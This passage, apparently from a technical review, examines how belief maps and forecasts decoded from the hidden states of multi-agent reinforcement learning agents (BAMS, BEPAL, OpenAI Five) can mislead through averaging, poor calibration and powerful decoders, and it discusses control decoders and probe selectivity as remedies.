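A decoder that outputs coordinates has the same problem if it trains on squared error. For a coordinate x and an output c, the expected error is

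E[(x − c)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − c)²,

so the best output is the mean. Suppose the prey is equally likely to be at (2,9) or (10,9), and the agent has already searched everywhere between them. The best output is (6,9), where the prey cannot be. Its expected squared error is 16, while naming either of the two possible cells would give an error of 32.

The mean can also suggest a search strategy where there is none. If a team has explored columns 1 to 6 of a 12×12 board and found nothing, the prey's average position is (9.5, 6.5), in the middle of the unexplored half. Huang, Khan and colleagues interpret early guesses that lean towards unexplored ground as an exploration-driven hypothesis, but averaging alone can produce such guesses. If the team had instead explored columns 5 to 8, the average would be (6.5, 6.5), in the middle of the explored area.

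Arrows that show predicted movement work the same way. If a teammate is equally likely to move one cell up or one cell down, the average movement is zero, and the arrow looks the same as it would for a teammate that is certain to stay put. An arrow pointing one cell to the right could mean that the teammate will certainly move one cell right, or that it has a 75% chance of moving two cells right and a 25% chance of moving two cells left. Huang, Katz and colleagues interpret shorter arrows as a sign of uncertainty, but a short arrow can also reflect a confident prediction of a short movement.

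Reporting a measure of spread with the mean would help. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent agent whose internal state has a location statistic and an uncertainty statistic. For the prey at (2,9) or (10,9), a mean and a standard deviation would give column 6, plus or minus 4. The reader could then see that the midpoint is unreliable, but not that only two columns are possible.

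Another solution is to treat the prey's position as one choice among 144 cells. The decoder then outputs 144 values that sum to one, and cross-entropy training pushes them towards the full distribution over positions. If two cells are equally likely, each gets 0.5 and the cells between them get 0. Gregor and colleagues similarly predict the agent's own position in discrete steps.

The further ahead a network predicts, the more an average can mislead, because more distinct futures become possible. Gregor and colleagues therefore expected networks that output a single prediction to gain less from training on distant futures than networks that model a whole distribution, and their experiments supported this.

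### When unobserved cells count as empty

The decoder learns to predict the labels in the ground-truth map, which may not mean what a reader assumes. Under Qiu's rule, a cell that no agent has seen counts as containing no prey. A 1 in the prey layer therefore means that the prey is in that cell and the team has seen it there. The decoder's best output for a cell is the probability that both are true.

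Take again the predator that has seen only its first, empty patch, with an exact belief of 1/135, or about 0.0074, for each of the other cells. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that teammates have already seen a particular cell, and that this is independent of where the prey is. The best output for that cell is then

0.25 · 1/135 ≈ 0.0019.

If the same chance applies to all 135 cells, their values add up to 0.25 instead of 1. The layer omits the other 0.75, which is the probability that the prey is somewhere the team has not looked. A dark prey layer can therefore mean that the team has not found the prey yet, even though the agent's hidden state contains a good deal of information about where the prey might be.

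The rule can also rank cells in the wrong order. A cell with a 0.05 chance of having been seen would get a value of only 0.0004, although the prey is just as likely to be there. If teammates usually announce a sighting and none has done so, the prey is more likely to be in this darker cell, so the brightest unexplored cell would be a poor choice of where to search.

Once the team has found the prey and shared that information, the distinction hardly matters, since the prey's cell is both occupied and seen. Before that, dividing the value in the prey layer by the value in the explored layer gives a rough correction. In the example, dividing 0.0019 by 0.25 recovers about 0.0074, but only under the assumption of independence. It would be safer to train a post hoc decoder on the prey's true position, whether or not any agent has seen it.

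### Calibration

A decoder is calibrated if its values match actual frequencies. Among all the cells to which it gives a value of about 0.7, the correct value should be 1 about 70% of the time. To check this, a researcher runs the decoder on games that it did not see in training, groups the outputs by size, and compares the average output in each group with the share of ones. Here is an invented example for the explored layer:

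| Decoded value | Number of cells | Average output | Share actually explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

This decoder is overconfident at both ends. Its average calibration error, weighted by the number of cells, is 0.055. A researcher could correct the values without changing the agents by learning a simple adjustment on one set of held-out games and testing it on another.

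Each layer needs its own check, because the prey layer has very different values from the explored layer. Before a sighting, nearly all the prey layer's outputs would fall into the group from 0 to 0.2, where an error from 0.0074 to 0.02 would be hard to notice. Narrower groups solve this. The held-out set should also consist of complete games, because neighbouring steps of one game are so similar that splitting them between training and testing would make the decoder look better than it is. If the prey is stationary, 500 games contain only 500 prey positions, however many steps they last.

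Calibration alone does not make a map informative. If teams have explored 60% of cells on average, a decoder that outputs 0.6 everywhere is calibrated but does not distinguish explored cells from unexplored ones. Blumenkamp and Prorok used average precision, which measures how well a decoder ranks the cells but does not measure calibration. A good report would therefore include both a calibration check and the loss on held-out games. Luo and colleagues give neither for their belief maps, so the brightness values are best read as rough indications.

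### How closely hidden states track exact beliefs

In small environments, researchers can calculate the exact belief and compare it with an agent's hidden state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) reports this comparison for recurrent agents trained only on reward. In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the other end. The researchers estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

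With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 relevant states, so the maximum mutual information is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. No agent with less than about 5 bits achieved the highest return in either maze. LSTMs, the type of network that BAMS uses, had trouble reaching either a high return or high mutual information.

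These hidden states thus contained nearly all the information in the exact belief. But the agent's moves in this maze have predictable effects, so the exact belief is always certain, and the result does not show that the agents tracked graded probabilities. Lambrechts and colleagues also tested a maze where 30% of moves went in a random direction, and a mountain walk with noisy altitude readings. Mutual information rose during training in these tasks too, but the researchers had no known maximum to compare it with. High mutual information also does not guarantee that a simple decoder can read the belief.

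Agents trained on reward seem to keep mainly the information they need. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables irrelevant to the reward, the hidden states lost information about them during training while gaining information about the relevant ones. A map layer showing something the policy doesn't need may therefore fade in agents trained on reward alone. A map loss counteracts this, and Lambrechts and colleagues suggest adding a loss that rewards hidden states for containing more information about the belief. They also found that mutual information fell as they made the agents act more randomly, which is another reason to test a decoder on the kind of games it will be used on.

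Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured how much of the belief a linear decoder can recover. They trained networks of 50 units to predict future rewards in two tasks modelled on experiments with mice, in which an odour announces a reward after a variable delay. The reward always came in the first task and was omitted 10% of the time in the second. The decoder explained 61% of the variance in the exact beliefs in the first task, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the second, up from 41%. Training therefore made the hidden states more like beliefs, but the decoder could partly recover the beliefs even from untrained networks.

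Networks with only two units predicted rewards accurately, even though the exact belief in these tasks covers 25 states and a decoder could recover much less of it from these networks. An agent can therefore play well and still give a poor belief map if it has found a shortcut that makes most of the belief unnecessary.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compares recurrent agents trained on many related tasks with ideal agents that update their beliefs exactly. The ideal agents' states predicted the trained agents' states and outputs almost perfectly. The reverse prediction was sometimes less accurate, as one would expect if the trained agents had dropped some details of the belief.

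Training on prediction appears to preserve more of the exact belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that agents with modules for predicting future observations came closer to exact beliefs than agents without them. Outside reinforcement learning, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that when transformers were trained to predict sequences from a process with hidden states, a linear projection of their internal vectors reproduced the pattern formed by the exact beliefs. Both results make it plausible that the map loss brings a predator's hidden state closer to the exact belief, but neither study tested agents that exchange learned messages.

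The exact belief is hard to calculate for a team of predators, but a researcher could adapt a benchmark from Hennig and colleagues, who used the exact belief's score on held-out data as the best score any decoder could reach. Suppose that on a 144-cell grid, one predator has seen 15 empty cells, and the whole team's observations, allowing for the one-step delay in messages, cover 60. Spreading the probability evenly over the cells the predator has not seen gives the prey's true cell a probability of 1/129, for a cross-entropy loss of 4.86. Using the whole team's observations raises that probability to 1/84, for a loss of 4.43. On average over many such moments, no decoder could achieve a loss below 4.43. If a decoder trained on the prey's true position averaged less than 4.86, the hidden state would have to contain information beyond what the predator itself had seen.

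## What published maps show about the agents' reasoning

Each published belief map shows a moment in a single game, and the researchers interpreted it by eye. Most of the maps also have a simpler explanation based on how the decoder was trained. The researchers did not test these simpler explanations, so they are only suggestions. One way to judge a map is to ask whether a decoder with information only about the average game would have produced it too.

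### BAMS at step 1: nearby prey

Luo and colleagues show maps for five agents on a 12×12 board. At step 1, each agent has information only about its own surroundings, yet each agent's map shows the prey near that agent. They interpret this as evidence that the agents "learned to be optimistic".

At least one of the five agents had probably seen the prey. The Gray agent reached it at step 2, and a predator moves one cell per step, so at step 1 the prey should already have been inside the 3×3 patch that Gray could see.

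The other maps are harder to explain. If a predator's patch is empty, an exact belief map would be darkest right around the predator.

The training data may explain the bright cells. A predator that reaches the prey stays there until the game ends, so many training examples show the prey in the agent's own cell. In an invented game of 20 steps, one predator sights the prey at step 8 and reaches it at step 9, and the other four arrive at steps 14, 16, 18 and 20. The prey appears on all five predators' ground-truth maps from step 8 onwards, which makes 65 maps. The predator is on the prey in 28 of these maps and one step away in another five, so the prey is within one step of the agent in about half of them. If predators and prey stood in random cells, the figure would be about 3%.

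The rule in Qiu's report strengthens this pattern because the prey appears on the ground-truth map only once an agent has seen it. The first map to show the prey therefore always has a predator right beside it.

The BAMS decoder uses one set of weights for all agents and all steps, so it may not fully distinguish a predator that has just started searching from one that is standing on the prey, as a perfect decoder would. In that case, the bright cells would be a decoding error and might not reflect what the agents expect. Researchers could check this by training a post hoc decoder on first steps only. If the bright cells disappeared, the apparent optimism would have come from the shared decoder.

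### BAMS at step 3: a sighting spreads

Gray and Green both sent messages at steps 1 and 2. At step 3, the prey layer of every agent's map is bright around (5,9), where the prey really is. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents learned the position from Gray.

Averaging cannot explain why five maps favour (5,9) at once. The game places the prey at random, so a decoder with no information about this game would not favour that cell. An agent's hidden state depends only on its own observations and the messages it receives, so any agent too far away to see the prey must have got the information through a message. The timing is consistent with this, because a message sent at step 2 can affect other agents' maps from step 3.

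The maps highlight an area around (5,9), not just that cell. The messages may encode the position only roughly, or the decoder may blur a precise position.

The explored layer shows a similar effect. The right side and centre of the board, which Gray and Green had explored, are bright on the other agents' maps. Green and Orange also appear on each other's maps at step 3, but they could see each other by then, so this does not show whether messages conveyed their positions.

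### Areas near silent teammates

Blue and Yellow sent no messages, but the other agents' maps show the left and bottom sides of the board as faintly explored, as if those agents expected someone to be there. Luo and colleagues interpret this as "a type of mutual understanding without direct communication". Qiu similarly writes that the agents reach a tacit agreement and seem to understand one another's intentions.

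A decoder that output only an average would produce much the same picture. By step 3, a predator moving in a straight line has seen 15 cells, so two have seen up to 30 of the 144 cells, or about 20% of the board. If a hidden state contains no information about where they went, the decoder's best output for a typical cell is about 0.2, which would look like a faint glow.

The glow might appear on the left and at the bottom because Gray and Green already make the right side and the centre bright, so a faint value is visible only elsewhere. The agents' habits could add to this. Luo and colleagues found that all agents learned to move in counterclockwise circles around a local region, keeping the border in view while staying as far from it as possible. With a 3×3 view, that means walking one cell in from the edge. The agents should therefore explore cells near the edges more often than average,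 and a decoder could learn to make those cells brighter in every game.

The glow can only reflect what predators usually do, because it cannot contain information about where Blue went in this game. If Blue had been in a different corner, still out of everyone's sight and sending no messages, the other agents would have received the same inputs. Given the same random draws, their hidden states and maps would also have been the same.

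In that weaker sense, the maps may well show knowledge about teammates. All predators share one network, so their habits are predictable. Qiu also suggests that elapsed time could be a source of information in the version of the game with moving prey. A decoder that could infer elapsed time from the hidden state would brighten unexplored areas as the game went on. If two silent predators walk independently in straight lines, the chance that at least one has seen a given cell rises from about 0.20 at step 3 to about 0.44 at step 10. On a series of maps, the brightening would look like agents keeping track of their silent teammates.

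*Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot communicate and can observe only one object at a time. Instead, all the agents watch the same outsider, called a witness, whose behaviour responds to the team. A network then estimates the state of the whole team from the history of these observations. In a predator-prey game, teams using this method succeeded in 92.0% of 1,000 episodes, compared with 13.3% for teams whose agents looked at different objects and used a model to predict the rest.

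Mehlman and colleagues found that the network recovered the position of the team's centre well, but even with this extra information it recovered the differences between individual agents poorly, no better than the other method did. Good coordination therefore does not show that each agent accurately represents where every teammate is.

In the basic BAMS game, the prey stands still, so predators cannot use its movements to infer where their teammates are. In another version, the prey runs away from the predators it sees. A predator that sees the prey flee to the left could infer that a teammate is on the right. Qiu reports that agents in this version tended to cooperate without messages, and the prey's movements may be one reason.

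### BEPAL: prey in unexplored areas

Huang, Katz and colleagues show three predictions by agent 3 in one game on a 12×12 board with ten obstacles, and one by agent 1. Each picture shows the predicted positions of all agents and the prey, with an arrow for each agent's predicted movement over the next several steps.

At step 11 no agent has found the prey, and agent 3's prediction places it in an unexplored area. Huang, Katz and colleagues say that this prediction motivates exploration, but it cannot do so directly because the policy never receives the decoder's output. Averaging alone would also tend to place the predicted prey in unexplored territory.

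Pritz and Leung published a figure that clearly shows this kind of averaging. In their game, treasures lie in three corners of a grid, but only one contains a reward. An agent learns which one by visiting an oracle in the fourth corner. Before the visit, the belief model's average prediction lies near the midpoint of the three treasures, where there is no treasure. After the visit, the predictions separate into three groups that match the true locations.

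This picture is easier to interpret than the one from BEPAL for two reasons. Pritz and Leung average each picture over 100 episodes and, after the visit, group the episodes by the true location, which shows that the prediction matches it. They also plot the model's own standard deviation, which is large before the visit, so readers won't mistake the midpoint for a confident guess. Pritz and Leung acknowledge that the other agent may already have visited a treasure and contributed some of the information.

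### BEPAL: shorter and longer arrows

By step 20, agent 3 has gone some time without important news, and its arrows have shortened. At step 21 it receives a message about the prey, and the arrows lengthen. Huang, Katz and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent becoming less certain and then more certain.

An averaging predictor would behave this way, because its arrows shorten when a teammate could go in several directions and lengthen once a message indicates which one the teammate will take. Arrow length can therefore reflect how much information the hidden state contains, even if the agent does not represent certainty separately.

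The arrows could also change length even when there is no uncertainty. A searching predator often turns, so it may end up only a short distance from where it started, while a predator heading for a known target moves more directly and gets further in the same number of steps. Researchers would need to compare the arrows with the teammates' actual movements over many games to tell these explanations apart.

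The change at step 21 is harder to attribute to averaging. At step 20, agent 1 has seen the prey and broadcasts the prey's position. Agent 3 has not yet received the message, and its picture still shows the team moving from the explored right side of the board to the unexplored left side. At step 21, after the message arrives, agent 3's picture shows everyone heading for the prey's true location. The two agents' pictures at step 20 come from the same decoder and the same state of the game, so any difference between them must come from the agents' hidden states.

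### BEPAL: rewards and a moving prey

Huang, Katz and colleagues also plot agent 3's predictions of its teammates' future rewards in the same game. The predictions start negative, rise gradually and then change suddenly when the team finds the prey. The researchers interpret the gradual rise as a sign of steady progress in exploration.

The gradual change in the plot could come from the step number alone. A searching predator can lose at most another 1.45 at step 11, 1.00 at step 20 and 0.50 at step 30, so a decoder that could extract only the step number from the hidden state would tend to predict smaller losses as time passed, even if the search were going badly. The step number would not explain the sudden change at the moment of the sighting, so that change does reflect information about this game.

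In the 2026 version of the paper, Huang, Khan and colleagues follow one agent, Predator 2, as it searches for a moving prey. At step 3 no predator has seen the prey, and the predicted position of the prey is far off. By step 5 Predator 1 has seen the prey and reported it. The prediction for Predator 2, which still cannot see the prey, shifts towards the true position and matches the direction the prey is fleeing. At step 7 the predicted and true positions are nearly the same.

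The shift at step 5 is good evidence that the message changed Predator 2's hidden state. The cause of the improvement by step 7 is less clear, since Predator 2 may have been close enough by then to see the prey itself. Huang, Khan and colleagues go further and describe the predictions as "not auxiliary artifacts but actionable internal models". The maps show that the information was available to Predator 2's policy, but it would take an intervention to show that the policy acted on it.

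### OpenAI Five: forecasting a team's movements

An older set of pictures comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, a system that played against the world champions in April 2019, controls each hero with an LSTM. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders to predict from the LSTMs' hidden states which parts of the map each hero will reach and which enemy buildings it will attack. The researchers drew the predictions as lines from the heroes to these places, so viewers could often see the target of an attack before it began.

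These decoders trained alongside the agents, but almost none of them influenced what the agents learned. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on the system, explains that the training program blocked their gradients at the hidden state, so a wrong forecast of an attack changed the decoder's weights but not the LSTM's. Only the gradient from the forecast of which team would win reached the LSTM, with a very small weight. The information needed to forecast attacks therefore entered the hidden states as the agents learned to play the game, whereas the BAMS map loss directly trains agents to store what the map displays.

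Forecasting an attack requires labels from the future, which were not always available. A game lasts about 40 minutes on average, but the training program received it in slices of 34 seconds, or 256 steps. Raiman and colleagues solved this with discounted labels:

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900.

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and smaller on each earlier frame. If the slice ends before the event, the program replaces the missing label with the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted in the same way. Information about an attack can thus travel backwards through many slices during training. Critics learn to estimate distant rewards by the same method.

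| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 120 seconds | 900 | 0.37 |

The output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. A value of 0.61 could mean an attack that is certain to happen in 60 seconds or a 78% chance of one in 30 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns that the values for enemy buildings are not calibrated probabilities.

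### How well the forecasts worked

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. They converted the outputs to yes-or-no forecasts with a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 other games. They measured recall and the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high. Forecasts of the team's own attacks on buildings were best with hidden states from about version 10,000 of the agent. Forecasts of the enemy's attacks kept improving up to version 56,000, the last tested.

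The researchers also recorded when a decoder first correctly forecast each event. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and earlier forecasts for later versions of the agent.

The labels limit this range. With a threshold of 0.5, a decoder that matched its labels perfectly could not signal an attack more than 83 seconds in advance, because earlier labels would be below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the limit would be 27 seconds. Raiman and colleagues do not give the threshold, so the reported range may partly reflect how they set up the forecasts, and not just how far ahead the hidden states contain information about attacks.

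Examples from the games against the world champions include successes and failures. In the first game, the decoders forecast an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the forecasts also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders forecast an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend it, the forecast disappeared.

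*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another failure, an attack by two heroes on a tower. The forecasts that the heroes would help destroy it rose during the attack, then fell to zero after human players chased the heroes away. Half a minute later, the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower without them. The drop was correct because the forecasts covered only the heroes' participation.

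### Plans or predictable situations?

Raiman and colleagues take the forecasts as evidence that the agents plan. But an observer can often predict an attack from the situation alone. For example, if five heroes are walking towards a weakly defended tower, they will probably attack it.

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) describes networks that learned from recorded StarCraft games to predict hidden and future features of the game. The networks had no access to any player's hidden state, but their predictions still raised the win rate of a strong StarCraft program that used them.

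Raiman and colleagues' own results also suggest that a successful forecast does not in itself reveal a plan. Their decoders also forecast the enemy's attacks from the hidden states of the defending heroes, and an enemy's attack cannot be the defenders' own plan. The researchers also replayed the first game against the champions to agents from a separate training run. As these agents improved, their forecasts of which team would win approached those of the original system, although they had not chosen any of the moves. Agents that are only following the situation can therefore produce similar forecasts, at least for the outcome of the game.

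Agreement between teammates' forecasts is also limited evidence of a shared plan. In several cases, the forecasts for all five heroes pointed to the same building, and all five took part in the attack. Each hero receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game, and nearly all of them are the same for the whole team, so we would expect the forecasts to be similar. In other cases, the forecasts correctly left out one or two heroes who were busy elsewhere on the map, but the heroes' positions alone might have been enough to predict this.

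A fairer test of planning would compare a decoder that uses the hidden state with one that uses only recent observations. If the hidden-state decoder predicts attacks better, the hidden state contains useful information that the other decoder could not extract from those observations. That information could be a plan, but it could also be a memory of earlier events or a better summary of the situation.

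### Which interpretations hold up

Averaging can account for the bright areas near silent teammates, the guesses in unexplored territory and the shortening arrows. The nearby prey at step 1 may be a decoder error. Changes that follow a message are harder to explain by averaging. When maps for distant agents start to show the prey in the right place, information about this particular game must have reached their hidden states. This happens by step 3 in the BAMS game, at step 21 in one BEPAL game and by step 5 in the other. In the first BEPAL game, agent 3's map changes exactly one step after agent 1 broadcasts the sighting, which matches the communication delay.

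These are only three games, selected for publication. A stronger test would cover several hundred and record the decoded value at the prey's true cell in a distant agent's map just before and just after a message about the prey arrives. Researchers could compare the change with that in games where the sender's gate stayed shut. An average that only drifts with time would change equally in both groups.

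Raiman and colleagues compared forecasts decoded from OpenAI Five's hidden states with later events in 1,000 games. We can therefore say with some confidence that the hidden states contain information about coming attacks, but it is still unclear whether that information amounts to a plan.

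## How much of a map the decoder supplies itself

A decoder can produce a plausible map from a vector that contains no information. If we replaced every hidden state in BAMS with 64 zeros and trained a decoder on them, the decoder would learn to output the average ground-truth map, which could be mistaken for an agent's cautious estimate of the explored area.

A decoded map combines information from the agent's hidden state with what the decoder learned about typical games. Separating the two requires suitable scores and control experiments.

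### What a decoder can add

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses while sensing only their own movement. The agents followed walls and reached their goal in 95% of episodes. A separate decoder, trained afterwards, turned an agent's memory into a floor plan. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder drew another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

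Houses have many corridors, and the decoder saw many floor plans in training, so it could have added the second wall on the map itself. Wijmans and colleagues therefore call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient" for predicting places the agent has not visited. The agent may also have learned about corridors, but the second wall does not prove that it did.

A decoder can also calculate facts that the vector does not contain directly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. One of the paper's decoders estimates the remaining reward. The paper suggests that this decoder probably counts the squares the agent will step on, since their number almost fully determines the reward.

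A decoder could draw an accurate belief map even if the agent had no record of which cells it had seen. Suppose a predator always walks counterclockwise, one cell in from the edge, and its hidden state contains only its position and the number of steps so far. A decoder that has learned this route could trace the path backwards and draw the explored area correctly.

### Why a low error proves little

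Luo and colleagues report no accuracy score for their belief maps, and even their tests with other team sizes and numbers of obstacles measure only steps and communication rates. The map loss would not have been very informative, because a decoder can keep it low without showing the prey. If one of 144 cells contains the prey, a decoder that leaves the prey layer dark is wrong about only that cell, and its mean squared error is 1/144, or 0.0069. Under Qiu's rule, a dark layer is correct until an agent sees the prey, so if that happens halfway through the game, the average error falls to about 0.0035.

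A more informative score is the gain in log-likelihood over the base rate. It treats the layer as a probability distribution over the prey's position:

G = average of log₂ [q(x) / q₀(x)],

where x is the prey's true cell, q(x) is the probability the decoder gives it, and q₀(x) is its base rate, here 1/144. The table compares the two scores for several possible outputs.

| Output in the prey layer | Mean squared error | Gain in bits |
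|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.0069 | undefined |
| 1/144 everywhere | 0.0069 | 0 |
| 1/9 in nine cells, one of them correct | 0.0062 | 4.0 |
| 1/2 in two cells, one of them correct | 0.0035 | 6.2 |
| 1 in the cell next to the prey | 0.0139 | minus infinity |
| 1 in the correct cell | 0 | 7.2 |

Narrowing the search from 144 cells to nine would be very useful to a predator, but it reduces the squared error by only 11%. Both scores are worse for a confident near miss than for a vague answer, so reporting the distance between the brightest cell and the prey also helps.

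Average precision is another option. With a single prey, it equals one divided by the rank of the prey's cell when cells are ranked by brightness, so a layer scores 0.33 if the prey is in the third-brightest cell. Ranking the cells at random scores about 0.04 on average, and an entirely dark layer scores 0.007 because all cells tie.

For the explored layer, the base rate should be the average map for the same step of the game. Otherwise a decoder that extracts only the step number can score above the base rate.

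Rare answers cause a similar problem in other games. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained decoders to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square of a Sokoban board, or "never" if it won't. A decoder that received only the board predicted "never" for almost every square, and about 83% of those predictions were correct. Its F1 score was 0.90 for "never" and 0 for three of the four directions.

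Bush and colleagues therefore average the F1 scores of all five answers, weighting each answer equally. Their published figures give an average of 0.23 for this decoder and 0.85 for one that reads the last layer of the agent's memory.

### Control decoders

The decoder that received only the board is a control. A control decoder has the same design as the real one but gets less information, so the difference between their scores indicates what the missing information contributed. Four controls would be useful for belief maps.

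| What the control decoder trains on | What it can still use | What the real decoder's advantage measures |
|---|---|---|
| The current observation | the visible patch and typical layouts | memory and messages |
| An untrained agent's hidden state | whatever a random network retains | the effect of training the agent |
| Hidden states computed without incoming messages | the agent's own observations | the contribution of messages |
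| Shuffled labels: hidden states paired with maps from other games | typical layouts | all information about this particular game |

One control gives the decoder only a predator's observation. In BAMS, this observation is a grid the size of the board, so it also reveals the predator's position. Adding the step number would strengthen the control, which could then detect a decoder that reconstructs a predator's path from its habits.

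Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained agent, with random weights, along the trained agent's path so that both memories came from the same experience. They scored the decoded floor plans by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the decoded and true plans divided by the total area the two cover. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones.

The decoder in this experiment had about 3.9 million weights in its first two layers alone. Its size cannot explain the gap, because the control decoder was just as large. An untrained network can still be a hard control to beat, since Hennig and colleagues could partly decode exact beliefs from their network even before training it.

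A researcher could replay a BAMS agent's recorded observations through its network with the combined message set to zero, then train a new decoder on the resulting hidden states. Replaying keeps the agent on the same path, which it might leave if it played without messages. A new decoder is needed because the original was not trained on hidden states like these. If the new decoder could not locate a distant prey that the original could, the information must have come from messages. This test would not show whether the agent acts on that information.

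**Shuffled labels.** Wijmans and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled-label test on decoders that estimate an agent's earlier positions. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metres with the correct memory and 3.2 metres with memories from other episodes. For belief maps, the best version would pair each hidden state with a map from the same step of a different game, so that the control decoder can still use the elapsed time.

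### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels shows how well a decoder can do without information about the game, but not how easily it can memorise arbitrary facts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for such memorisation in language research, where decoders are usually called probes.

Hewitt and Liang's decoders take the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for the words of a sentence, and predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a decoder has to memorise the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

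| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three decoders do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any tags, so its score of 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent grammar. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

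Selectivity can also distinguish networks that have almost the same decoding accuracy. A linear decoder reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the former and only 20.6 on the latter. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the decoder for the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

For belief maps, the predator's own cell could replace the word. A researcher would give each of the 144 cells a random yes-or-no label and train the decoder to output the label of the predator's current cell. If the decoder learned these labels as easily as it learned whether a given distant cell had been explored, it could be memorising the area typically explored for each predator position.

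### Simple or powerful decoders

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple decoders. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. If the aim is to measure how much information a vector R contains about a fact T, the relevant quantity is their mutual information, which satisfies

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the fact before we see the vector, and H_q(T | R) is the decoder's cross-entropy loss. The right-hand side is the same kind of quantity as the gain G above. Any decoder gives a lower bound, which gets tighter as the decoder improves. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best decoder available and see no reason to penalise memorisation.

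They also point out that a language model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. By the same reasoning, a predator's hidden state cannot contain more information about the board than its past observations and messages do. A perfect decoder given that history would do at least as well as one given the hidden state.

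Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the vector with a simpler control representation. They compared vectors from the language model BERT with control vectors that represent each word without its context. BERT's vectors gave at most 12% more information than the controls about grammatical relations between words. For parts of speech, they gave more in only five of eleven languages, and the estimated gain was negative in several others. The true gain can't be negative here, so even these powerful decoders failed to extract some of the information.

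Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a decoder reached 74.48% on random tags and so appeared unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the decoder itself can learn random labels. If a vector clearly identifies the word, a random tag for that word is easy to look up.

If a linear decoder has one output per cell, it can learn prey positions on a randomly scrambled board as easily as the real ones, because only the order of its outputs changes. Its selectivity would then be low whether or not it had memorised anything.

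According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), selectivity and information gain have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy. Choosing between accuracy and cross-entropy may matter more than choosing between selectivity and information gain. Selectivity measured by accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16 with information gain and 0.06 to 0.13 with selectivity measured by cross-entropy.

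*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another solution, which scores a decoder by how compactly it lets us describe the labels and penalizes complexity. This removes the need to tune decoders for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline.

A powerful decoder is better for testing whether an agent's hidden state contains the prey's position at all. Because the BAMS policy has only one layer, a linear decoder is better for testing whether the position is in a form the policy could use immediately.

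Bush and colleagues also tested decoders that read a 3×3 patch instead of one square. For decoders that read the agent's memory, this raised the number of weights from 160 to 1,440, but the average F1 score rose only from 0.85 to 0.90. The average score of decoders that read only the board doubled from 0.23 to 0.46. Most of the information was therefore already available in the agent's memory at the square in question, and the decoder had little left to compute.

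### When training puts the map into the agent

None of these controls can show what BAMS agents would have represented without the map loss. That loss trains the hidden state to contain whatever the map displays, in a form the decoder can read. Even if a decoder passed every control in the table and was highly selective, the map would still reflect what the designers trained the agents to encode.

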